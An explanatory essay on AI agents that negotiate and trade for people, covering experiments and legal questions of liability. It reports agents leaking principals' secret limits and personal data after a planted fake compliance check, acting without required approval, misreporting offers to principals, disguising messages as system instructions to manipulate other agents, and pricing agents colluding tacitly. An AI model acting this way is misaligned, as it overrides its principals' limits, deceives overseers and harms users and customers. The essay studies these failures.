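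The models were much better at respecting a price limit than at keeping it secret. Sixteen of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. The agent, which ran on the best model in the test, asked for $165 and added that its client would file a formal complaint unless the credit was at least $145. The provider was scripted to exploit such slips and gave exactly $145.

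Pressure from false deadlines and invented legal caps made no measurable difference to the success rate, but instructions planted in the other side's messages lowered it by 12 percentage points on average. When one message included a fake automated compliance check, an agent replied with its client's home address and passport number.

Liu tried three remedies on one of the models. Adding a checklist of the agent's duties to the prompt had no significant effect. Code that blocked unauthorised steps removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but it didn't check the agent's messages, so the agent revealed as much as before. Stricter instructions reduced the breaches, but an agent can keep almost any secret by refusing to deal, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent. The success rate fell too.

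These rates probably overstate the problem for the best commercial agents, because Liu tested no leading commercial model and ran the tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. Still, depending on the model, agents acted without a required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, even though asking took only one of their ten turns and the simulated principal always answered at once.

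### When an agent should ask

Real people are slower to respond. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent.

Suppose Ben offers €165 but wants to collect the bicycle from Ana's home tonight. The sale is worth €15 more to her than her limit. If she minds giving a stranger her address, doing so is as bad for her as losing €100. Her agent thinks that she doesn't mind with probability $p$. If it agrees at once, she gains on average

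$$15 - 100(1-p)$$

euros. If it asks, the interruption costs her, say, €1, and there is a one-in-five chance that Ben buys another bicycle before she replies. She will refuse if she minds, so asking is worth

$$0.8 \times 15p - 1.$$

The agent should give out the address without asking only if it is more than about 95 per cent sure that she doesn't mind, and decline without asking only if it is more than about 92 per cent sure that she does. Otherwise it should ask. If giving out the address against her wishes were only as bad as losing €20, the agent could go ahead without asking once it was more than 50 per cent sure that she didn't mind. An agent should therefore save its questions for decisions where a mistake would be serious, which is why it was more useful to ask about Matt Robb's address than about the price of his keyboard.

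The rule depends on the agent judging accurately how well it knows its principal. An agent that is right about 61 per cent of preferences but expects to be right about 95 per cent will ask far too rarely. The rule also applies only to preferences, not to explicit instructions. If Ana has told her agent always to ask before giving out her address, it must ask even when it is 99 per cent sure of her answer.

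In practice, the drawbacks of asking are mostly that the agent has to wait and the person has to give it attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents waiting for human input account for 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. These findings come from office work rather than haggling, but Ben would have the same problem if his agent approached twenty sellers at once and had a question about each.

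Asking people more questions can also make their answers worse. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. The company's coding tool, Claude Code, therefore has a Plan Mode, which shows the user the whole plan and asks for approval once. This suits programming better than bargaining, because an agent can't plan the other side's moves. The two prices in Liu's test are a better model for Ana. She could let her agent accept €180 or more, refuse anything below €150 and ask her about offers in between. A wider gap between the two prices gives her more control but also more interruptions. The agent's pauses may also reveal information to Ben. If it accepts €185 at once but pauses over €170, he can guess roughly how low he can go before it has to ask her. The scripted opponent in Liu's test ignores such pauses.

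All of this assumes that the answer reflects what the principal thinks, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) casts doubt on that. Fifty professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts went with that option 86 per cent of the time. This needn't have made their work worse, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, but their approval was weak evidence of what they would have chosen by themselves. If Ana's agent tells her that €165 is a fair offer and asks whether to accept, her yes may mostly reflect its advice. The agent would learn more by asking how she feels about a pickup at home before recommending anything.

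An agent that asks its principal to approve an offer also has to describe the offer correctly. In 27 per cent of negotiations in Liu's test, one model asked its principal to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered. The other models did so in up to 7 per cent.

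## What happens when representatives bargain and trade

In Liu's test, only one side had a principal, and the other side followed a script. When two people each have an agent, a good result for one can come from value the agents created together or from money the other person lost. Any sale of Ana's bicycle to Ben creates the same €70 of value, and the price only divides it. A better agent for Ana might complete a sale that would otherwise have failed. It might also raise the price from €165 to €190, which moves €25 from Ben to Ana.

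### An office flea market

In Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude agents trade employees' real belongings. It ran the experiment in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and published it in April 2026. In interviews of less than ten minutes, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and at what prices. Each then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging service, and nobody could step in or approve anything. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

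The agents did all this in four separate markets at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, an all-Opus one, and participants didn't find out which until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in the real market closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Of those asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

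| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price a seller gets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

*The p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if the model made no difference. The two price effects compare sales of the same items and use all 782 deals from the four markets. The other rows use only the two mixed markets.*

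The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so $2.50 a deal is noticeable. In one case the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. Anthropic warns that although models were assigned to people at random, the deals that took place were not random. If Opus agents were also better at finding promising partners, the price figures overstate their skill at haggling.

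The seller and buyer effects nearly cancel. The estimates imply that upgrading both sides from Haiku to Opus would change the price by only 23 cents, so the better model's effect on prices was mostly to move money from one colleague to another. The two extra deals per person could be new value, but in a mixed market they could also be deals that an Opus agent took from a Haiku agent. The published totals don't show which. The real market, which was all-Opus, had 186 deals and the other three averaged 199, but that average includes another all-Opus market.

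Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents'. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out. The evidence is suggestive at best, because 28 people are too few to reveal a modest preference, and deals that are unfair in opposite directions can average out to a 4. On the other hand, these participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, which ordinary customers won't.

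Tough instructions made no clear difference to prices. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to his colleagues. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the gap shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggression paid 56 cents more than others, a difference easily explained by chance. The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions, since one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, as its principal had asked. The quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. However, the participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with money from their employer, and few of them had much reason to drive a hard bargain.

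### Better terms or more deals

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which instructions mattered much more. For a chance at prizes, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which they could test and refine. The agents then met one another in a round robin of 180,098 negotiations. Some were only about the price of a chair or a table. Others were about a rental or employment contract with several terms, where both sides can gain if each gives way on what matters less to it. A language model, GPT-4.5, scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pushing one's own interests).

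Overall, warm agents earned more for themselves, created more joint value and left a better impression on the other side. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones in the contract negotiations, and dominant agents got better terms. Warmth helped by keeping talks from breaking down. In the negotiations over price alone, dominant agents claimed more even counting the talks that failed.

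Suppose that a friendly agent sells Ana's bicycle 95 per cent of the time and gets her an average of €30 of the €70 when it does, for an average gain of €28.50 per attempt. A tough agent that gets her €40 is just as good for her if it closes about 71 per cent of sales, but Ben's average gain falls from €38 to about €21. A principal who looks only at their own results can therefore be indifferent between two agents even though one produces a quarter less joint value than the other.

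MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. Other agents routinely walked away from one called "The Art of the Deal", whose author had told it that only winning mattered. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get as much value as possible, and did well at both. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its aims and walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, which few people would have the patience to do.

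These are correlations, since nobody assigned warmth at random. People who thought to ask for it may have written better prompts in other ways. AI agents also rated how satisfied the other side was, and in a check their ratings matched human ratings only moderately well (a correlation of 0.58). Toughness can also succeed when a refusal does little harm. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, purpose-built statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but they still gained more than the 216 human participants or the language models. The language models created about as much total value as the people did.

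The competition's results are compatible with Project Deal's. The contestants designed whole prompts around winning, whereas most of the Anthropic employees in Project Deal mentioned a negotiating style only in passing during a short chat. The competition could also detect much smaller effects, because it had more than 200 times as many negotiations as Project Deal had deals.

### Agents measured against bargaining theory

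Both of these studies compare agents with one another, while *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, compares them with the rational bargainers of game theory. In its negotiations, the buyer knows how strong demand will be and the seller doesn't. They take turns proposing a contract that fixes a quantity and a payment, and every round of delay reduces the deal's value. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about what the other knows, and updates those beliefs from the offers it sees. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

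The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4 per cent of the highest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and this delay cost between 21 and 34 per cent of the highest possible profit, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat this cost as a stress test, because two programs may complete a round in seconds. The loss would be real if every round had to wait for a manager's approval.

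More capable models created more value. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 per cent of their negotiations. Middle-tier models did so in 0.6 per cent, and flagship models never did. A firm using a cheap model could avoid most of these contracts with an automatic profit check before signing.

The split of the profit depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable the model was. When the same model acted for both sides, the buyer's share averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. When flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, Google's took 67 per cent as the buyer and 48 per cent as the seller, while Qwen's took only 27 per cent as the seller. A firm could therefore choose a highly capable model and still do badly because it was selling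 rather than buying.

This qualifies the lesson of Project Deal, which compared two models from one company. Among OpenAI's models, Liang and Xu found the same pattern as Anthropic did, though the effect was sometimes small. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent.

The strongest influence on the division was a number in the prompt. Each agent's prompt stated how much of the deal's value each side would retain after another round of delay, so both agents knew how patient the other was supposed to be. Differences in these numbers explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment produced. A classic model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows why patience matters. If Ana's agent makes the first offer and both sides know everything, she gets

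$$\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}$$

of the total, where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the fractions of value that Ana and Ben keep after each round. If both are 0.9, Ana gets 53 per cent. If hers is 0.95, she gets 69 per cent, because Ben's agent knows that she can afford to wait.

A principal can write any number into the prompt. Ana might lose 10 per cent of the value each round but tell her agent that she loses only 5. Liang and Xu call the number in the prompt strategic patience, to distinguish it from the principal's actual loss from waiting. This is another case of strategic delegation, and it works only if Ben's agent believes the number. If Ben does the same, the formula gives Ana 51 per cent, and neither gains much. The formula assumes that the first offer is accepted. If two agents with exaggerated patience take three rounds to agree, as agents in this study typically did,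 Ana and Ben actually lose 19 per cent of the value.

### The advantage of answering first

A shopper's agent usually has to find a seller before it can bargain. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied the whole process in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. The market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent looks for a business that meets every requirement, such as empanadas and free parking, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, and pays for an order.

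To the customer, an order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order is worth nothing. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for a suitable one is $22 better off, but if it comes without the parking they required, they are $18 worse off.

When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain customers could have had. The commercial models did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but still better than a shopper who picks the cheapest place with the right menu and never asks about anything else. So the conversations between agents were useful, because the businesses' agents supplied facts that weren't on the menu.

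In the restaurant market, customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. Going from three search results to a hundred lowered customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (which Bansal and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The third offer almost never won, and the fastest business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

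Accepting the first offer does harm only when a later one is better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit explains part of the damage from long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. The market operator could remove this advantage fairly easily by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The simulation didn't let anyone learn from earlier orders, so customers kept using agents that had bought the wrong meal.

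Some agents also gain by manipulating the other side's agent, for example by disguising messages as system instructions. This worked on several models in both Magentic Marketplace and the negotiation competition.

### High prices without an agreement

A shop that competes with other shops can gain at its customers' expense even if no agent treats any of them unfairly. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high without ever agreeing to do so, because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Suppose two sellers each earn €100 a week at a high price and €60 at a competitive one. A seller that undercuts the other earns €150 for one week, until the other follows and both are stuck at €60. Let $\delta$ be the value to a seller of a euro next week compared with a euro now. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

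$$\frac{100}{1-\delta} \ge 150 + \frac{60\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.56. If the rival takes two weeks to notice the cut, the threshold rises to about 0.75. Software makes collusion easier in this respect, because it can check a rival's price every few minutes.

Programs can reach such prices by themselves. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs that learn by trial and error which price earns the most can learn to charge more than the competitive price in a repeated game. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would do the same without special training. Their agents, which ran on GPT-4, set prices for competing firms over hundreds of rounds. Each agent saw past prices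 and sales and could leave notes for itself, but it couldn't send messages to the others. The agents were told to earn as much as possible in the long run, and nobody told them to collude.

The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on prompt wording that most shop owners would consider harmless. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the prompt pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war. Liability for this collusion is hard to assign because neither owner asked for it and the prompts look innocent.

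The competing agents in these experiments were nearly identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the example above, if one seller's agent has a $\delta$ of 0.5, undercutting is worth €210 to it and keeping the price high only €200, so it will cut its price however patient its rival is. Real competitors use different models with different instructions, so experiments with matched agents probably exaggerate the danger. A market in which most sellers rent the same agent from the same supplier would be closer to the experiments.

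Rivals can also avoid competing by selling different things. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models running firms that sold several goods divided the market by specialising in different goods, without exchanging messages. It also describes a kind of collusion that doesn't require competitors, in which a platform and its sellers can separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents, such as their preference for certain offers. Shoppers then pay more without the platform and sellers having agreed on anything.

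Nobody knows how common any of this is in practice. According to *Institutional AI*, a 2016 study found that automated repricing was widespread on Amazon's marketplace. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. Neither fact shows that prices are higher as a result.

### Why delegation can also make people more generous

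In an experiment reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegation raised contributions to a common goal. Six players each start with 40 units of money and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. The game is a simple model of problems such as climate change, where people have to pay now to avoid a disaster later.

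If all six players give 2 units every round, they exactly reach the target and each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing while the others give only their fair share, the fund ends at 100, short of the target, and that player keeps an average of 4 of their 40 units. But a player who expects the others to give nothing should also give nothing, since one person can't reach the target alone. Everyone giving 2 units and everyone giving nothing are both equilibria, so a group can fail because its members don't trust one another.

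Groups reached the target more often, and contributed more, when participants let artificial agents play for them. Participants had to choose an agent's behaviour before the game began. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that this worked as a commitment, because someone who has delegated can't lose their nerve halfway through or stop contributing in anger at a player who gave nothing in the early rounds. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants also wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people. These agents followed simple rules, so the result may not apply to language models that revise their plans in every round.

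Han and colleagues list as an open question whether delegation makes people more or less cooperative. Agents cooperated well with one another in both the pricing experiments and the fund, so the two results don't conflict. A seller that refrains from undercutting gives up an immediate gain for the sake of the group, as does a player who pays into the fund. But the players pay for their own protection, while the sellers' profits are paid for by their customers, who lose more than the sellers gain because some of them stop buying. In the terms of the delegation game, collective capability is high in both cases, but the customers are not part of the game.

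The agents also sustain cooperation in different ways. Pricing agents keep prices high because they track rivals' prices and would respond to a cut. The agents in the fund experiment did well partly because their owners couldn't change them after a disappointing result. A regulator who wanted less collusion might therefore limit how quickly pricing programs can react to competitors. A group funding something together might want agents that are hard to reprogram midway.

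### Whole markets of agents

Shahidi and colleagues expect large benefits if most people use agents. An agent can compare far more offers than a person would, which rewards firms for making better products instead of better advertisements. It can also avoid traps such as phone contracts that don't suit a customer's usage. They expect haggling to become more common, and an agent could start negotiating over a holiday rental a year and a half ahead. Rothschild (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, similarly expects that buyers and sellers who both use agents will communicate more easily and have more options.

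Shahidi and colleagues are cautious about how far this will go. Many economists predicted that the internet would make sellers charge nearly the same price for the same thing, but it mostly didn't, partly because sellers made comparison difficult. The agents in Magentic Marketplace were also far from the ideal shopper in this argument, since most contacted only a few businesses and did worse when they had more to choose from. These are weaknesses of particular models, and better ones may not have them.

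Congestion is harder to fix with better models. Suppose 100 people apply for 100 jobs and each sends five applications. An applicant whose agent sends 50 gets ten times as many chances. If everyone's agent does this, each employer has to read 50 applications instead of five, but there are still only 100 jobs, so applicants are no better off on average. Employers could use agents to read the applications, but an application that takes no effort is weak evidence of how much the applicant wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect platforms to charge for things that used to be free. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets website owners charge programs for reading their pages.

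*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to the risks of inequality and instability. People with better agents will get better deals, and agents can bargain so often that small advantages add up. The gap in Project Deal, $2.50 a deal, would come to $2,500 over a thousand purchases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) also reports wide differences in negotiating skill between agents in consumer deals. These differences matter mainly where people haggle, because a skilled negotiator gains nothing at a shop that charges everyone the same listed price.

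One remedy that Tomašev and colleagues consider comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each person's agent would get the same amount of a special currency and bid in an auction for shared resources such as computing time. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would rather have what somebody else got. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would be left out. Project Deal gives some support to the first concern. Everyone there started with $100, and people with Opus still got better prices, although the agents haggled rather than bidding in an auction.

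The fear of instability rests on an analogy with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have turned a fall in American share prices into a sudden collapse by reacting to one another faster than people could intervene. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents bargaining at similar speed could cause a similar collapse, and that the damage could spread to the rest of the economy. None of the bargaining experiments could have detected this. The negotiation competition paired agents off separately, Magentic Marketplace didn't let agents learn from past trades, and Project Deal lasted a week and involved a few hundred household items.

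Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A crash in the agent economy would then do less harm outside it. But the barrier would also slow ordinary purchases, and an agent economy cut off completely from the human one would be useless, because Ana's agent has to be paid in money she can spend.

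## Who answers for what the agents do

Ana tells her agent never to sell the bicycle for less than €150. The agent misjudges the negotiation and sells it to Ben for €120, and neither Ana nor Ben sees a message until the deal is done. Welfare regret measures how much people lose from such a deal, but it doesn't determine who should bear the loss. That depends on four questions.

| Notion | Question | In Ana's case |
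|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Whose act does the sale count as? | Probably Ana's, because she used the agent to sell |
| Authority | What had she permitted? | A sale at €150 or more |
| Liability | Who pays for the €30 shortfall? | Ana, Ben or the company that supplies the agent |
| Accountability | Who must explain what happened, and can put it right? | Mostly the supplier, which holds the records and can change the software |

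If Ana had sold the bicycle herself, she would have been responsible in every sense. People therefore rarely need to tell these senses apart until they delegate.

### When two programs make a contract

A contract normally requires two parties to agree, so it may be unclear whether Ana and Ben have one. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 addresses this problem, and every U.S. state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached.

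The Act's drafters were thinking of a carmaker's computer that orders parts automatically, and reasoned that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. In their official comment, they treated an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. They also anticipated machines that learn from experience, and left courts to adapt the definition to them. Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law still determines its terms and whether a mistake undoes it. The Act lets someone who presses the wrong key while dealing with a machine withdraw under strict conditions, but this doesn't help Ana, because her machine made the mistake.

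The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. According to the published text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions, for example by accepting a platform's rules. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution only connects the action to a person. It doesn't settle who pays, and it leaves open any claim Ana may have against her agent's supplier.

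An optional article limits the rule. Ben can't rely on the sale if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. He can honestly believe that a price of €120 is a bargain, but he should realise that something has gone wrong if the price is €1.20. If Ben has also delegated, though, he may not have seen the price, and it isn't clear whether what his agent could have noticed counts as his knowledge. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on the state of mind of people who act through machines, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

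The Model Law also prevents a party from escaping a legal duty merely because it used an automated system. Air Canada had tried to avoid liability in a similar way in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

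The tribunal didn't need to treat the chatbot as an agent, because it was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had carelessly given him false information, and that he lost money by relying on it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case was fairly easy because Air Canada chose the chatbot, ran it and could correct it. Ana only rents her agent, so if it misinforms Ben, it is less obvious that she was careless.

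### Where agency law fits and where it fails

The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others, which American lawyers call the law of agency. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses them as a guide to the problems that machine agents raise, but applying them directly is harder. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that legal agency requires the agent to agree to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and software doesn't agree to anything. Kolt notes that the law also requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. Under these rules, the software acting for Ana doesn't legally count as her agent.

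The rules on authority are still useful because people's instructions are always incomplete. Under agency law, an agent may do what is necessary or incidental to the task, but must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that one can use these rules to judge whether an agent stayed within its authority even if the principal never mentioned the act. Telling a buyer where to collect the bicycle is arguably incidental to selling it, but telling him when Ana will be on holiday isn't.

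The rules on liability fit less well. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's objection that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. The more independently the agent acts, the less likely the principal is to be liable, so a company could escape liability by failing to control its software. Simon Chesterman adds that agency law presumes the agent bears some responsibility. If Ana isn't liable for what a human dealer does, the injured person can usually sue the dealer, but if the dealer is a program, there may be nobody to sue.

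Kolt agrees that copying agency law naively would make this worse, and proposes asking how well each party involved could have prevented the harm and what resources each has to repair it. This largely answers Oliver, because a company that could have controlled its software but chose not to would be a natural defendant. The second question is harder to defend on its own, since it could make a rich company pay for a poor user's carelessness.

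Agency law is more helpful on when liability should arise. A principal can be liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who build and run AI agents. But the existing rule covers only foreseeable harm, and nobody can foresee everything a language model will do. Agency law also expects more care from agents with special skills. Applying that standard to machines could encourage large developers to avoid specialised products and leave them to companies with less money for safety.

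*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises this whole line of work for relying on common law and leaving out other traditions, such as civil law. Ana and Ben trade in euros, so they probably live in a civil-law country. The UNCITRAL text avoids much of this problem by leaving each country's law of agency unchanged.

### A ruling about whose act it was

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and buy things there. Amazon said it had not authorised this and sued Perplexity under a 1986 anti-hacking law. A lower court ordered the assistant off Amazon in March 2026. An American appeals court lifted that order on 4 August, holding that "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" was the customer, not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). MediaPost's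 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place in September.

The decision depended on how the messages travelled. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the judges recognised that the assistant needs both the customer's direction and Perplexity's instructions, but still treated the access as the customer's. At the hearing, one of them had suggested a different analogy, in which the customer hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. A Reuters report on Stockopedia quotes him as saying, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy."

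*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and stressed that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Cooley notes that the ruling is preliminary and leaves open claims for breach of contract and other wrongs. The result could be different for an agent that acts more independently or contacts Amazon from its developer's servers. This might matter for Muse, which runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides. The route an agent's messages take is a reasonable test for an anti-hacking law, but a poor guide to who should pay for a bad purchase, because customers can hardly tell which route is used and it doesn't affect how well the agent shops.

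A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law removes the excuse that the tribunal in British Columbia rejected, but doesn't determine how to divide the loss between a developer and a user.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Under the UNCITRAL rules, the €120 sale counts as Ana's, and Ben can probably keep the bicycle. A court would probably reach the same result if a human dealer had made the sale, since Ben had no way of knowing Ana's limit. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, Ana is bound if her own conduct led Ben to reasonably believe that the dealer could agree to that price, even if she had privately forbidden it.

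Permission to buy something isn't the same as agreement to everything in the contract. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* distinguishes authorising an agent to buy, say, a replacement filter from assenting to the terms of that purchase. The user may not have considered whether the filter could be returned. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) asks whether a payment provider should treat a purchase as authorised once the most important conditions are met, or make the user approve the terms every time. Requiring approval every time would prevent more disputes but make the product less attractive. Large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of such disputes to the payment platform, but small merchants often lack the bargaining power to do so. The loss may therefore fall on the weakest negotiator, whether or not they could have prevented it.

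Ana's remaining claim is against the companies behind her agent. The developer trained the model, the deployer turned it into a selling agent, and the platform runs the marketplace, though one company may do all three. The developer could make the model follow instructions more reliably, but knows nothing about this sale. The platform doesn't know her limit unless she entered it there. The deployer is in the best position to enforce the limit, because it has her instructions and controls the software that completes the sale.

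Suppose one sale in a hundred falls below the seller's limit, by €30 on average. The expected loss is then 30 cents a sale. If an automatic price check costs the deployer 1 cent a sale, it is worth having. Such checks are realistic, since a similar one worked well in Liu's test. If Ana knew how often each agent failed, she could pay a little more for one with the check, and it would matter less who was liable. She doesn't know, so making the deployer liable gets the check to customers who wouldn't have thought to ask for it.

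This argument doesn't make the deployer liable for every disappointing price. If the agent sells for €151 when Ben would have paid €220, it has stayed within its authority, and the user would have to show that it bargained carelessly. The user must also be able to prove what the limit was. Goodwin warns that a customer who merely regrets a purchase can plausibly claim that the agent had no authority to make it, which is one reason to keep a signed record of the instructions.

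Product liability law may not help Ana either. The European Union's 2024 directive treats software as a product, but it lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad price. She would probably have to rely on the contract that the deployer wrote and she agreed to.

### Two obedient agents and an injured outsider

Suppose two delivery companies each tell a routing agent to find the fastest legal route. Both agents choose a small private bridge whose owner lets vans use it. The bridge can safely carry 20 vans an hour, but each company sends 15, and the combined traffic causes damage that costs €9,000 to repair. Each agent did what its company asked, and neither company's vans would have damaged the bridge on their own.

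Attribution and authority are straightforward, because the trips belong to the companies and were within their instructions, but liability is harder. Lawyers often ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's act. If either company had stayed away, only 15 vans would have crossed each hour, so both caused the damage by this test. But if a third company had also sent 15 vans an hour, any two of the companies would have overloaded the bridge without the other, so none of the three caused the damage by this test. Courts can avoid this absurd result by asking whether each contribution was substantial. However, a claim for carelessness also requires that the companies could have foreseen the harm, and each may have known only about its own vans.

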